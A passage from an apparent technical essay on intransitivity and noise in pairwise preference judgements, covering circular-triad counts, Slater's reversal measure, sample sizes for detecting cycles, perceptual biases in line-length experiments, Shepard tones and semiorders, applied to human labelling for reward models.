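| Cheese | Biscuit, apple | 2 | 1 |
| Apple | Meat | 1 | 0 |

Six foods make 20 triads, of which 15 have a double winner, so $d = 5$.

The coefficient of consistence, $\zeta$, compares $d$ with the largest number of circular triads that $n$ items can produce:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{24d}{n^3 - n} \quad (n \text{ odd}), \qquad \zeta = 1 - \frac{24d}{n^3 - 4n} \quad (n \text{ even})$$

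The coefficient is 1 when there are no loops and 0 when there are as many as possible. The number of loops is highest when wins are spread as evenly as possible. An odd number of items can all win equally often, but with an even number, half must win one more comparison than the rest, so the formulas for the two cases differ. For six items the maximum is 8 loops, so the dog's 5 loops give a coefficient of 1 − 5/8, or 0.375.

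The example in R Documentation is labelled "moderate consistency", which seems generous. Five of the dog's 20 triads are circular, which is the quarter we would expect if every answer were a coin toss.

Random answers therefore give an average coefficient above 0. Substituting the chance count into the formulas gives an average of $3/(n+1)$ for an odd number of items and $3/(n+2)$ for an even number. That is 0.75 with three clips, 0.375 with six and 0.14 with twenty. An engineer should not compare coefficients from sets of different sizes, and should always check $d$ against the chance count. R Documentation describes a test of $d$ against chance, which is exact for small sets and otherwise uses an approximation that may be wrong for fewer than eight items.

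A count of circular triads far below chance shows that the rater was not guessing, but noise alone can still produce many of them. With ten clips, which make 120 triads, a rater who has a true order but misjudges a tenth of the pairs at random will produce about 11 circular triads on average, which gives a coefficient of consistency of about 0.73.

Some researchers have instead tested whether people give intransitive sets of answers more often than chance would predict. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) points out that this test becomes useless as the number of items grows, because almost every possible set of answers is intransitive. With three items, 2 of the 8 possible sets are intransitive, and with five, 904 of the 1,024 are. With ten, only about one set in ten million is transitive, so even if every rater gave intransitive answers, the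 group would barely exceed the chance rate.

### Counting reversals instead

In 1961 Patrick Slater proposed a different measure, the smallest number of answers one must reverse to make all the answers fit a single ranking. Maas and colleagues call it Slater's $i$.

For the dog, $i$ is 2. Four of the five loops include the choice of apple over meat, so reversing that choice removes all four. The fifth is biscuit over pear, pear over cheese and cheese over biscuit, and reversing any one of those choices breaks it. This gives three equally close rankings, which all start with meat and chocolate and end with apple but put the other three foods in different orders.

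The dog's choices contained as many loops as random choices would produce on average, yet reversing only two of them would have made the rest fit a ranking. There can be many loops even when few choices need reversing, because one choice can belong to many loops. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of 102 numbered shapes, in which someone always prefers the higher number except in one pair. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one loop, while preferring 0 to 101 creates 100, one for each shape in between.

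In general, reversing one answer between two items that are $k$ places apart in an order creates $k - 1$ loops. Suppose two raters judge ten clips that both rank from A to J:

- One rater slips once, picking J over A. This creates 8 circular triads, and $i$ is 1.
- The other slips twice, picking C over A and F over D. This creates 2 circular triads, and $i$ is 2.

The first rater looks four times as inconsistent as the second by Kendall and Babington Smith's count, but only half as inconsistent by Slater's. Neither measure can detect a slip between neighbouring items, such as choosing B over A, because the answers still form a perfect ranking.

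The difference helps identify the source of the noise. Under Thurstone's law, most slips occur between clips that are close together, where they create few loops. A careless click can fall on any pair, including the best and worst clips, where it can create many loops. A high triad count with a low $i$ therefore suggests a few careless clicks, though an ambiguous clip could have the same effect.

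Slater's measure has one clear statistical justification. If a rater has a true order and misjudges every pair with the same probability, below one half, the order that needs the fewest reversals is also the one most likely to be true. However, known exact methods for finding $i$ can take time that grows exponentially with the number of items, whereas the triad count needs only the number of wins for each item.

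### A true scale still produces loops

The rater from the Case V example, whose proportions of 76%, 69% and 88.5% fit a single scale exactly, still produces some loops. If that rater judges each pair afresh, the three answers are independent, and the chance of each loop is a simple product:

| Loop | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0.76 × 0.69 × 0.115 | 6.0% |
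| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0.24 × 0.31 × 0.885 | 6.6% |
| Either | | 12.6% |

The rate of circular triads would be higher if the clips were closer together, approaching 25% as they became indistinguishable. Finding such triads in a set of labels does not rule out an underlying scale.

An excess of one loop over its reverse does not prove a real cycle, because noise can also produce one loop more often. In the Bradley–Terry model the two loops are equally likely, at 6.5% each for proportions of 76%, 69% and 87.6%. He and Natenzon credit Duncan Luce with proving in 1959 that this equality is equivalent to the model, as long as no choice probability is zero. Other kinds of noise do not have this property. For example, the rater who slips on a tenth of pairs produces one loop nine times as often as its reverse.

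Several economists nonetheless used this comparison to support regret theory, in which people choose partly to avoid later regret and are expected to fall into one particular loop. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* argues that the theory could pass such a test even if the predicted loop almost never occurred, as long as the reverse loop was even rarer.

The overall rate of loops is more informative than their direction, provided the engineer can measure it for one triad. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the amounts by which the probabilities of A over B, B over C and C over A exceed one half. If the answers are independent, multiplying out the two products gives

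$$P(\text{loop}) = \tfrac{1}{4} + ab + bc + ca.$$

In a majority cycle all three amounts have the same sign, so loops occur more than 25% of the time. A long-run rate below 25% therefore rules out a majority cycle in that triad. Moderate stochastic transitivity implies a rate of at most 25%, so a higher long-run rate rules it out, and with it every version of Thurstone's law. Such a rate does not prove a majority cycle, because the rater with proportions of 95%, 95% and 55% has a definite order and still produces loops 41% of the time.

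### Repeating the same three pairs

A majority cycle would refute a scale if it persisted when the same rater judged the same closed triad many times. A triad is closed if the rater compares all three of its pairs. The next table gives the chance that the majorities for the three pairs form a cycle, for three raters whose answers are all independent.

| Rater | 1 answer per pair | 5 answers per pair | 151 answers per pair |
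|---|---|---|---|
| On a scale (76%, 69%, 88.5%) | 12.6% | 2.6% | Almost 0% |
| Cannot tell the clips apart (50% each) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| In a majority cycle (60% each) | 28% | 35% | 98% |

Repeating each comparison and taking the majority answer soon removes the loops of a rater who has a clear order of preference. It does not help with a rater who cannot tell the clips apart, because that rater's majorities are random however many answers go into them. The engineer therefore has to show that each majority is too large to be due to chance.

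Suppose the true proportion for one pair is 60%. The engineer wants to distinguish this from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The normal approximation, a standard method that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, gives the number of repeats:

$$N \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 152$$

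The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. One pair therefore needs about 150 repeats. That number falls to about 37 if the majority is 70% and rises to about 620 if it is 55%.

A closed triad has three pairs, so 150 repeats of each make 450 judgements. If each test has an 80% chance of succeeding, the chance that all three succeed is only 0.8³, or 51%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 240 repeats of each pair, or more than 700 judgements. Testing one triad this thoroughly could use all the labels for a task in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues.

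Counting loops would take even more judgements, because the number of loops contains much less information than the proportions for the separate pairs. To distinguish the 28% rate in the bottom row from 25% with the same risks of error, the rater would have to judge the whole triad about 1,300 times, or 3,900 judgements.

A strong cycle takes far fewer judgements to find. Anyone who applies the hopper rule with its rough ties exactly will give the same three answers every time. If an engineer suspects this loop in advance and asks about each pair five times, a rater who is guessing has only a 1 in 32 chance of giving all five expected answers for any one pair, so fifteen judgements in total could be enough. Maas and colleagues' method for turning repeated choices into a ranking also separates stable preferences from changing ones, and can overrule only the changing ones. If the stable answers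 form a loop, the method stops, because the cycle may be genuine.

Between these extremes, a moderate number of repeats can detect only fairly large majorities. In a 1969 experiment on choices between gambles, Amos Tversky presented each pair 20 times. With 20 repeats, the same one-sided test would detect a true proportion of 80% about four times in five, but a proportion of 60% only about one time in eight.

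All these calculations assume that each answer is a fresh judgement. A rater who remembers picking C over A and does so again out of habit can turn one slip into what looks like a stable cycle. Tversky put unrelated choices (decoys) between the repeats to make earlier answers harder to remember. An engineer who tests only the most suspicious loop after seeing the answers will also find too many cycles, because five clips contain ten triads and twenty possible loops. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend testing all the constraints together.

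To test whether one person's preferences form a cycle, a study needs to ask that person 150 times rather than ask 150 people once each. Pooled answers from different people can form a Condorcet cycle, in which the majority preferences are circular even though each person's ranking is consistent. Even a cycle from one rater refutes only a fixed scale with noise. A different test is needed for a mixture model, which lets the rater's ranking change between occasions, as the adviser's did.

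## How consistent raters are when they compare physical quantities

Comparisons of length, weight and duration have right answers, so experiments on them can show when a rater is wrong, as well as when two answers conflict. These experiments also show how closely a rater's errors resemble the noise in Thurstone's law.

### Errors are common near equality

In *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, Duffy and Smith (2023) asked 119 people to choose the longer of two lines on a screen, and paid them more the longer the line they chose. The lines were 5.6 to 14.9 cm long, and the two in a pair differed by 1 to 40 pixels (about 0.5 to 19 mm). People could see only one line at a time, but could switch between them as often as they liked, with no time limit. Each person judged each of 60 pairs twice, which gave 14,280 choices.

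The table shows how often people picked the longer line in some of these pairs. Each percentage comes from 238 choices.

| Difference (pixels) | Longer line 160 pixels | Longer line 240 pixels | Longer line 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| 3 | 66.4% | 63.9% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 76.1% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| 10 | 89.5% | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| 20 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| 30 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 95.8% |
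| 40 | 100% | 99.6% | 97.1% |

People's accuracy rose gradually from near chance when the lines differed by one pixel to almost perfect when the shorter lines differed by 30 or more. Longer lines were harder to judge. Interpolating from the table gives 75% accuracy at a difference of about 5 pixels for the 160-pixel line and about 8 pixels for the other two, or roughly 3% of the length in each case.

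The psychometric function is the curve that relates the probability of an answer to the physical difference between the items. For a choice between a left and a right line, one can write it as

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{\ell}{2} + (1-\ell)\,F\!\left(\frac{d-b}{s}\right)$$

- $d$ is the length of the right line minus the length of the left line.
- $F$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as the cumulative normal or the logistic.
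- $s$ is the spread of the noise. A larger spread makes the curve shallower.
- $b$ is the bias towards the left. The right line has to be longer by $b$ before the rater picks it half the time.
- $\ell$ is the lapse rate, the share of answers that the rater gives at random.

If $b$ and $\ell$ are both zero, a normal $F$ gives Thurstone's Case V and a logistic $F$ gives the Bradley–Terry model, with physical length as the scale. The noise is then symmetric, because a rater is equally likely to err whichever side the longer line is on.

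The pooled line choices fit a single order very well. The 60 pairs included 56 closed triads. All 56 satisfied moderate stochastic transitivity, so none was a majority cycle, and 54 also satisfied the strong condition. In one of the two exceptions, people picked a 238-pixel line over a 236-pixel line 55.5% of the time and the 236-pixel line over a 232-pixel line 71.0% of the time, but picked the 238-pixel line over the 232-pixel line only 68.5% of the time. The 2.5-point gap between 71.0% and 68.5% is smaller than the standard error of either proportion. Duffy and Smith simulated the experiment 100 times with identical raters on a single scale, and the median number of exceptions was also two.

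### Whether the noise is normal

Duffy and Smith fitted both the normal and the logistic curve to their data and compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for a better model. In the simplest version, the logistic curve scored 14,169 and the normal curve 14,221. The logistic curve scored lower in 17 of 18 versions. They conclude that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential distribution, the one that leads to Bradley–Terry.

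The one exception was the best-fitting version, which used the logarithm of length and gave each person their own sensitivity and side bias. There the normal curve scored 12,748 and the logistic 12,749, practically a tie. Pooling people with different sensitivities produces a curve with longer tails than a normal curve, and the logistic curve has longer tails too, so some of the logistic curve's advantage in the other versions may come from differences between raters. The researchers' method identified the right distribution in at least 92% of test simulations, but the simulated raters were all identical.

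When extended to sets of more than two items, the Bradley–Terry model also implies that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on the other items available. A related experiment supports this. In *An economist and a psychologist form a line*, Duffy and Smith (2025) offered people between two and six lines. At medium difficulty, people who chose one of the two longest lines picked the longest 81% to 85% of the time, regardless of how many other lines were available.

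### Lapses

A rater who blinks or clicks the wrong button can get even the easiest pair wrong. Christiano and colleagues build a lapse rate of 10% into their reward model, which means they assume raters answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers will be wrong on average, so the psychometric function can't rise above 95%.

The lapse rate for lines was much lower. On the four pairs with a longer line of 160 or 240 pixels and a difference of 30 or 40, people made 4 errors in 952 choices. If all 4 were lapses, the lapse rate was about 0.8%. These people had money at stake and as much time as they wanted, and the researchers had excluded one participant who chose the longer line less than half the time. Contractors who spend 3 to 5 seconds on a pair of clips may well lapse more often.

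Even a very low lapse rate can distort a fitted curve. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, describe an observer who tries to detect a visual stimulus at six intensities, in blocks of 50 trials. At the highest intensity, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks on the last one and guesses wrong. Accuracy in that block falls from 100% to 98%. If the analyst assumes that the curve must approach 100%, this one error lowers the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560.

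This happens because maximum-likelihood fitting finds the curve that makes the observed answers most probable. Under a steep curve, an error at the highest intensity is almost impossible, so one such error outweighs a lot of evidence from the other trials. Flattening the whole curve makes the error less improbable. If the analyst instead lets the ceiling fall slightly below 100%, the slope is 1.062, almost unchanged.

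In simulations by Wichmann and Hill, ignoring lapses (errors unrelated to the stimulus) made the estimated slope of the fitted curve up to 30% too low. Collecting more trials only narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong value. Fixing the curve's ceiling, the highest accuracy it can reach, in advance worked only when the chosen value was within about one percentage point of the true one, and a single observer's estimated ceiling could vary between 95% and 100%. They recommend estimating the ceiling from the data, within a range of 94% to 100%, and encouraging or possibly replacing any observer who needs a lower one.

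An engineer who ignores lapses when fitting a preference scale will likewise get scores that are too close together.

### Order and position

In 1860 Fechner observed that people's comparisons of two weights depended on which one they lifted first. *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions* reports that researchers have since found this time-order error in hearing, vision and taste. *Duration discrimination* explains that the error shifts the psychometric function sideways. The point of subjective equality, at which a person gives each answer half the time, no longer falls where the two items are physically equal.

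People make the same error when they judge which of two things they prefer. Hellström asked people which of two successive colour patterns or jingles they preferred. They gave more weight to the second item than to the first, and on average favoured the second.

In the line experiment, people had a slight overall bias towards the left, but this bias varied a great deal between individuals. Fitting a separate side bias for each person improved the model's Akaike score by 1,094 points, compared with 218 for fitting a separate sensitivity. People also slightly favoured lines that were higher on the screen or nearer its edge. In the fitted model, placing a line 100 pixels higher than its rival, or 100 pixels nearer the edge, raised its chance of being chosen about as much as making it one pixel longer.

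A position bias can create a false majority cycle. Suppose a rater who sees two identical clips picks the left one 60% of the time. An engineer shows this rater three identical clips in pairs, always with A to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A. The rater will make each of these choices 60% of the time: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Repeating the comparisons hundreds of times would seem to confirm the cycle, although it comes entirely from the layout. If the engineer randomises the sides, all three proportions go to 50%.

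Order can also affect how well people tell two items apart. Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues (2024), in *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement*, combined experiments in which people compared a fixed standard with an item that varied, presented one after the other. People usually needed a smaller difference to reach 75% accuracy when the standard came first. The average effect was 0.61 standard deviations for durations and 0.86 for other quantities.

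Thurstone's law cannot easily explain this. Like the classical theory that Luce and Galanter set out in their 1963 chapter "Discrimination", it is a difference model. In these models, a judgement depends on the difference between two impressions, and reversing their order should not change how well people discriminate.

One explanation is that people compare the second item with a running average of the first item and earlier ones. Suppose the standard lasts 500 milliseconds, the comparison lasts 540, and the running average starts at 500. If the standard comes first, the average stays at 500 and the person compares it with 540, a difference of 40. If the comparison comes first and the old average has a weight of 0.3, the new average is 0.3 × 500 + 0.7 × 540, or 528. The person then compares 528 with 500, a difference of 28.

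*Internal reference updating in visual duration discrimination* points out that this account does not easily explain some experiments on very short durations, in which people did better when the standard came second. Clips of a hopper have no fixed standard, but a rater who watches them one after the other could still confuse the memory of one clip with an impression of the usual standard.

### The previous answer, and drift

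Answers also depend on earlier answers. In *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making*, people choosing between "left" and "right" were more likely to repeat their previous answer, although the stimuli came in random order. The effect was still detectable three trials later. *Adaptive History Biases Result from Confidence-Weighted Accumulation of past Choices* describes someone judging the direction of moving dots who gave one answer in a streak of eight repeats, then the other in a streak of five. Unlike a constant side bias, such a streak is brief and can favour either answer.

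Counting how often people repeat an answer can miss this dependence. In *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox*, observers repeated their previous choice 50.6% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. After the researchers accounted for what the observers had seen on the previous trial, 31 of the 34 had a bias towards their previous choice.

The line experiment showed a similar bias, equal to about one pixel of length. Even a bias this small violates the assumption that answers are independent, which the loop rates and sample sizes in the previous section depend on. Separating the repeats with decoys, as Tversky did, and randomising the sides would reduce the problem.

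Raters also became less accurate during the line experiment, by about 0.03 percentage points per trial, or 3.6 points over 120 trials. By the end, they made each choice almost 8 seconds faster than at the beginning and looked back and forth less often. Fatigue, boredom and impatience could each explain this pattern.

When Duffy and Smith doubled the pay, people looked more often but were not more accurate. This is weak evidence about incentives in general, because an extra pixel was worth only 10 cents at the higher rate and 5 cents at the lower, and people were paid for one randomly drawn choice out of 60 at each rate.

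### Where circular triads come from

The line data imply that circular triads are more common when the lines are closer in length. If a rater answers each pair independently, with probabilities equal to the pooled proportions, lines of 238, 236 and 232 pixels will produce a circular triad 21% of the time, compared with 6% for lines of 250, 240 and 230 pixels.

Tyumeneva, Sudorgina and colleagues (2022), in *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, compared loops in judgements of physical quantities with loops in judgements of motives. They asked 252 university students to compare themselves, their mother and their best friend, in pairs, by age, height and weight. The students also compared reasons for going to class, such as interest in learning, fear of trouble with exams, and habit. In both tasks they could answer "equally".

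The researchers excluded five students, four of whom had claimed to be older than their mothers. The other 247 students gave intransitive judgements on about 2.6% of triads for the physical quantities, and the highest rate was 4%, for weight. The rate for motives was 8% (178 of 2,223 triads). Earlier studies of psychological attributes had found rates of 5% to 8%.

Slips alone could explain both rates. If every answer were a strict choice, a rater with a true order who slipped on 2.7% of pairs would produce loops in 2.6% of triads, and one who slipped on 8.8% would produce them in 8%. So the students may simply have made about three times as many slips when they compared motives.

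Students can be expected to slip more often when comparing motives than when comparing ages, because two motives may be almost equally strong, whereas students know that their mother is decades older than they are. The statements about motives were also ambiguous. When the researchers asked which type of motive each statement expressed, 38% of students gave at least one answer that differed from the questionnaire's classification, and those students were more likely to produce loops or ties.

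The students answered each pair only once, so the study cannot show whether anyone had a majority cycle. The 2.6% figure reflects memory as well as perception, because the students were recalling familiar people rather than looking at them. It also slightly understates carelessness, because the researchers used the age question to screen out careless students.

Only 80 of the 247 students produced loops in the motive task. If every student had had the same independent 8% chance of a loop in each of their nine triads, about 130 would have produced at least one, so some students were more prone to loops than others. The students with loops may have found the comparisons harder, and were not necessarily careless, because on a separate rating scale they put interest in learning and lack of motivation closer together than the other students did.

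Hendel (1977), in *Intransitivity on paired-comparisons instruments*, tested whether circular triads (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) come from particular items. He gave 634 high-school and college students questionnaires about vocational needs, foods and potential partners, each with 190 pairs. The number of circular triads was related mainly to differences between the students, although some questionnaires produced more than others.

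Raters comparing line lengths all face the same physical differences, but when they compare items by preference, how much better one item seems than another varies from rater to rater. A rater who produces many loops may therefore be inattentive or may just find the items equally good. An engineer can tell which by adding a few pairs with an obvious answer, because only an inattentive rater will get some of them wrong.

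### How a fitted scale treats different errors

Errors in pairwise judgements can be symmetric noise, lapses or directional bias. The next table shows the distance an engineer would infer from a single pair with the Bradley–Terry model if the true distance was 1 or 3. The biased rater picks the left of two identical clips 60% of the time.

| Type of error | True distance 1 | True distance 3 |
|---|---|---|
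| Usual symmetric noise | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Twice the usual symmetric noise | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Usual noise and a 10% lapse rate | 0.89 | 2.28 |
| Usual noise and left bias, better clip always on the left | 1.41 | 3.41 |
| Usual noise and left bias, better clip always on the right | 0.59 | 2.59 |
| Usual noise and left bias, sides random | 0.96 | 2.93 |

Symmetric noise that is the same for every pair changes only the unit of the scale. Lapses preserve the order of the clips but shrink large distances more than small ones. Directional bias adds or subtracts 0.41 here, so it can reverse the order of two clips that are less than 0.41 apart. Randomising which clip appears on the left prevents these reversals and leaves distances only slightly too small. An engineer who recorded which clip was on the left can also estimate the bias by adding a constant for the left-hand clip to the log-odds.

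## Perceptual judgements that run in a circle

Line lengths have a true order, and people's errors in judging them fit that order with some noise. In a few experiments, though, attentive people have made perceptual judgements that seem to form a loop. Some of these loops are majority cycles, which no scale can fit. Others involve only answers of "the same", which a scale can fit quite easily.

### Shepard's tones

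A note an octave above another sounds higher but also, in a way, like the same note. Pitch therefore has two components: height, which runs from low to high, and pitch class, which runs from C up to B and then back to C. In 1964 the psychologist Roger Shepard reported experiments with computer-generated tones that suppress height and preserve pitch class.

Each tone is a stack of pure tones an octave apart, so every component has twice the frequency of the one below it. A bell-shaped loudness curve makes the middle components loud and the highest and lowest almost inaudible. To make the next tone, the experimenter raises every component by a semitone (about 6%) and leaves the curve where it is. After twelve steps, a component that started at 200 Hz has reached 400 Hz and is as loud as the 400 Hz component was at the start. One component has faded out at the top and another has faded in at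 the bottom, so the thirteenth tone is identical to the first.

Listeners heard the tones in pairs and reported whether the pitch went up or down. Deutsch explains in *The Paradox of Pitch Circularity* (Acoustics Today, 2010) that when two tones were close together on the circle of twelve, listeners always heard the step as going the shorter way round. C♯ sounded higher than C, D higher than C♯, and so on up to B, but C also sounded higher than B. This tendency weakened as the tones moved apart. At half an octave, where both ways round are equally long, "up" and "down" were equally common across the group.

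The even split came from differences between listeners, not from guessing. When Deutsch looked at listeners one at a time, some heard C to F♯ as rising and G to C♯ as falling, while others heard the reverse. In the terms used here, the half-octave pairs produced more disagreement than inconsistency.

Three tones are enough for a majority cycle. C, E and G♯ are spaced four semitones apart around the octave, so the shorter way from each to the next is upwards. If listeners still follow the shorter way more than half the time at that distance, as the gradual weakening suggests, most judgements will put E above C, G♯ above E, and C above G♯.

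Putting the twelve tones on a line means cutting the circle somewhere. Cutting it between B and C gives a scale with C at the bottom and B at the top, which reverses the step from B to C and the order of many wider pairs. The twelve tones make 66 pairs. Six of these are half an octave apart, so neither way round the circle is shorter for them. The line orders 45 of the other 60 pairs correctly and 15 incorrectly, and cutting the circle elsewhere only changes which 15 are wrong.

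Letting the listener's ranking vary doesn't explain these judgements either. Any ranking of the twelve tones puts at least one of the twelve neighbouring steps in falling order. If each judgement followed some ranking, and the mix of rankings were the same for every pair, listeners would hear the neighbouring steps as rising at most 91.7% of the time on average. Proximity decided these close pairs entirely, so the judgements exceeded that limit, which rules out a mixture model as well as a fixed scale.

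Shepard could represent the tones faithfully as equally spaced points on a circle, and concluded that "a purely rectilinear scale" is not adequate for perceived pitch. Each tone has a position on the circle, but to predict which of two tones a listener will judge higher, one has to find the shorter way round from one to the other instead of picking the larger number.

The illusion needs a pattern that repeats under a fixed loudness curve. If the curve moved up with the components, the thirteenth tone would be an octave above the first, and the tones would form an ordinary rising scale. The components don't have to be octaves apart. Burns (1981), in *Circularity in relative pitch judgments for inharmonic complex tones*, produced the same illusion with components separated by other equal ratios.

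### Morrison's judgements of number

The other early report comes from H. William Morrison's unpublished 1962 doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan and concerns numerosity, the judgement of which of two collections has more items. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, mentions it as "some evidence" of predictable intransitivity, and in the same sentence calls Shepard's result a "striking circularity", but does not describe Morrison's displays or the size of the effect. That mention is weak evidence for a claim about how people perceive number.

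The word "predictable" matters, though, and a later paper explains why. Morrison (1963), in *Testable Conditions for Triads of Paired Comparison Choices*, relaxed the assumptions of Thurstone's Case V to get 42 models. All of them still represent each stimulus by a spread of impressions along one dimension, but in most of them stochastic transitivity can fail. A small invented example shows how this can happen even to the weak condition. Suppose that each of three displays gives one of three impressions of number, each a third of the time:

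| Display | Possible impressions | Average | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | B, in 5 of 9 combinations |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | C, in 5 of 9 combinations |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | A, in 5 of 9 combinations |

A judge who always picks the display with the larger impression can still pick A over B, B over C and C over A on most trials, even though every impression is a number on a line. Thurstone's law excludes this case because it requires impressions to be normally distributed. The cycle therefore refutes his law, but it does not show that perceived number is circular.

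Morrison also concluded that a high rate of intransitive triads is not enough to reject any of the conditions in the paper. The experimenter has to predict which stimuli will cause the violations. Shepard's design meets this requirement, because the circle specifies the direction of every step before anyone listens.

### Intransitive indifference

A more familiar kind of intransitivity involves no cycle. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) imagines someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. This person is given 401 cups, which range from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but not between the first and the last. Indifference is therefore intransitive, because A can taste the same as B, and B the same as C, even though A and C taste different.

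Luce showed that a relation of this kind, called a semiorder, is essentially equivalent to a numerical scale with a just noticeable difference. In the simplest version the threshold is the same everywhere. If sweetness is the attribute, the drinker calls A sweeter than B exactly when

$$u(A) > u(B) + \delta.$$

Here $u$ is the scale value of a cup and $\delta$ is the threshold. Two cups taste the same when their values differ by no more than $\delta$. With a threshold of 3, cups at 100, 102 and 104 give the pattern above. Luce's theory also allows the threshold to vary along the scale, as it does for line lengths.

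Noticeable differences are still transitive. If A exceeds B by more than the threshold, and B exceeds C by more than the threshold, then A exceeds C by more than twice the threshold, so a loop made up only of noticeable differences cannot occur.

A threshold scale cannot fit every pattern of ties, which makes it testable. A semiorder must obey two rules, besides the obvious one that nothing beats itself:

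- If A beats B and B beats C, no fourth item can tie with both A and C. They are more than two thresholds apart, so nothing lies within one threshold of both.
- If A beats B and C beats D, then A beats D or C beats B. Whichever of B and D is lower on the scale must lose to both A and C.

For any finite set of items, these rules are also enough to guarantee that a scale with a constant threshold exists.

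The ties also help to order the items. Suppose the drinker can detect any difference of more than 50 hundredths of a cube. The first two cups taste identical, but the 52nd cup has 51 hundredths more sugar than the first and only 50 more than the second. It therefore tastes sweeter than the first cup but the same as the second, so the second must be sweeter than the first.

A contractor can answer "tie" for hopper clips A and B, "tie" for B and C, and still prefer C to A. These answers are consistent with each clip having a single value, as long as the engineer doesn't take "tie" to mean that two values are exactly equal.

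### The dispute over perceptual matching

Limited resolution alone does not make indistinguishability intransitive. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* describes a robot whose sweetness sensor gives one reading for 0 to 9 grains of sugar, the next for 10 to 19, and so on. If the reading depended only on the number of grains, all cups with the same reading would be indistinguishable, and indistinguishability would be transitive. The robot could then tell 9 grains from 10 but not 0 from 9. Luce's pattern arises only if the same cup can give different readings. For example, a run of sweet cups might dull the sensor, so that 112 grains gives a reading of 10.

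Dzhafarov and Perry (2014), in *Perceptual matching and sorites*, start from that variability and draw the opposite conclusion. People sometimes call even two identical stimuli different, so no single trial determines whether two cups match, and the experimenter has to compute the match from many answers. When people judge which of two stimuli is greater, the usual match for a stimulus is its point of subjective equality. If the proportion of "greater" answers rises steadily with the stimulus, there is only one such point.

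Two stimuli must differ in place or time for anyone to compare them, so a bias towards one position can affect any match. Such a bias need not make matching intransitive. If someone always sets the right line to 1.1 times the left, a 100 mm line on the left matches a 110 mm line on the right, which matches 100 mm on the left. As long as every match is unique and works in both directions, matching back and forth keeps returning to the same two lengths.

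With three positions, uniqueness and symmetry do not guarantee that matching is transitive, so Dzhafarov and Perry tested it in an experiment. Participants saw three circles, A, B and C, each with a fixed dot in the centre and a movable one. They adjusted the movable dot in A until its position matched the one in B, then adjusted C to match A, then B to match C, and repeated the cycle. Before each adjustment, the computer shifted the dot at random so that participants could not leave it where it was. If matching were intransitive in a consistent direction, each cycle would move the dots a little further the same way.

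Three participants, one of them Perry, each completed ten clockwise and ten anticlockwise sessions of 219 adjustments each. The dots did not drift, and most average changes per trip were a few seconds of arc, compared with about 62 for one pixel. Of 108 statistical tests, none was significant at the 1% level and two were at the 5% level, fewer than the five or so expected by chance. The researchers estimate that the tests would almost certainly have detected a drift of one pixel. The sample was small, and Dzhafarov and Perry say only that there is no evidence for intransitive matching, not that it is impossible.

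The obvious reply is that averaging removes what Luce was describing. Participants' settings varied from trip to trip, so they accepted a range of positions as matches, and the analysis tested only the centre of that range. One can instead say that people are indifferent between two stimuli if they choose each at least 25% of the time. Under Case V, with the common dispersion as the unit, two items 0.6 apart split 66 to 34 and two items 1.2 apart split 80 to 20. With three items spaced 0.6 apart, people would therefore be indifferent between neighbouring items but not between the first and third. Dzhafarov and Perry accept that a relation like this is intransitive. They object that the 25% threshold is arbitrary, and that one might as well call numerical equality intransitive because approximate equality is.

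That objection holds when the analyst chooses the cutoff. It is weaker when raters have a "tie" button, because they then set the cutoff themselves. In either case, the two sides are describing different relations: points of equality match transitively, but the bands around them do not. Both relations could exist on the same scale, so neither result gives an engineer a reason to abandon a scalar reward.

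### Being wrong is different from being intransitive

In *Gambling in the Visual Periphery*, Zhang, Morvan and Maloney (2010) also tested people on a cycle of three comparisons, and this time most people's judgements were intransitive. Observers judged which of two small targets would be easier to see. The targets differed in contrast (low, medium or high) and in eccentricity, the distance from the point where the observer was looking.

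The eight observers first did 1,620 trials in which they fixed their gaze on a cross and reported whether a faint dot was at the top or bottom of a square. This measured how well each of them saw each kind of target. Next they repeatedly chose which of two targets they would rather attempt later for money. They saw a coloured disc that indicated each target's contrast and a black frame that indicated its location, but not the targets themselves.

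The researchers then found pairs of targets that each observer treated as equally easy. For example, they fixed a low-contrast target and moved a medium-contrast target until the observer was indifferent. They did the same from medium to high contrast, and from high back to low. If an observer's judgements were transitive, the last step would return the low-contrast target to its original eccentricity, but for seven of the eight observers it ended further out.

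A drift like this implies a strict loop if observers also prefer the nearer of two targets with the same contrast. For example, using invented numbers, an observer might treat low contrast at 5° as equal to medium at 8°, medium at 8° as equal to high at 11°, and high at 11° as equal to low at 7°. That observer should prefer low at 6° to high at 11°, high at 11° to medium at 8.2°, and medium at 8.2° to low at 6°.

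All eight observers were also inaccurate. Three overestimated how much contrast affected their vision and five underestimated it. The fifth observer passed the test of transitivity even though their indifference points were off by 2.2° on average. Two others had smaller errors, 1.6° and 1.9°, but failed the test.

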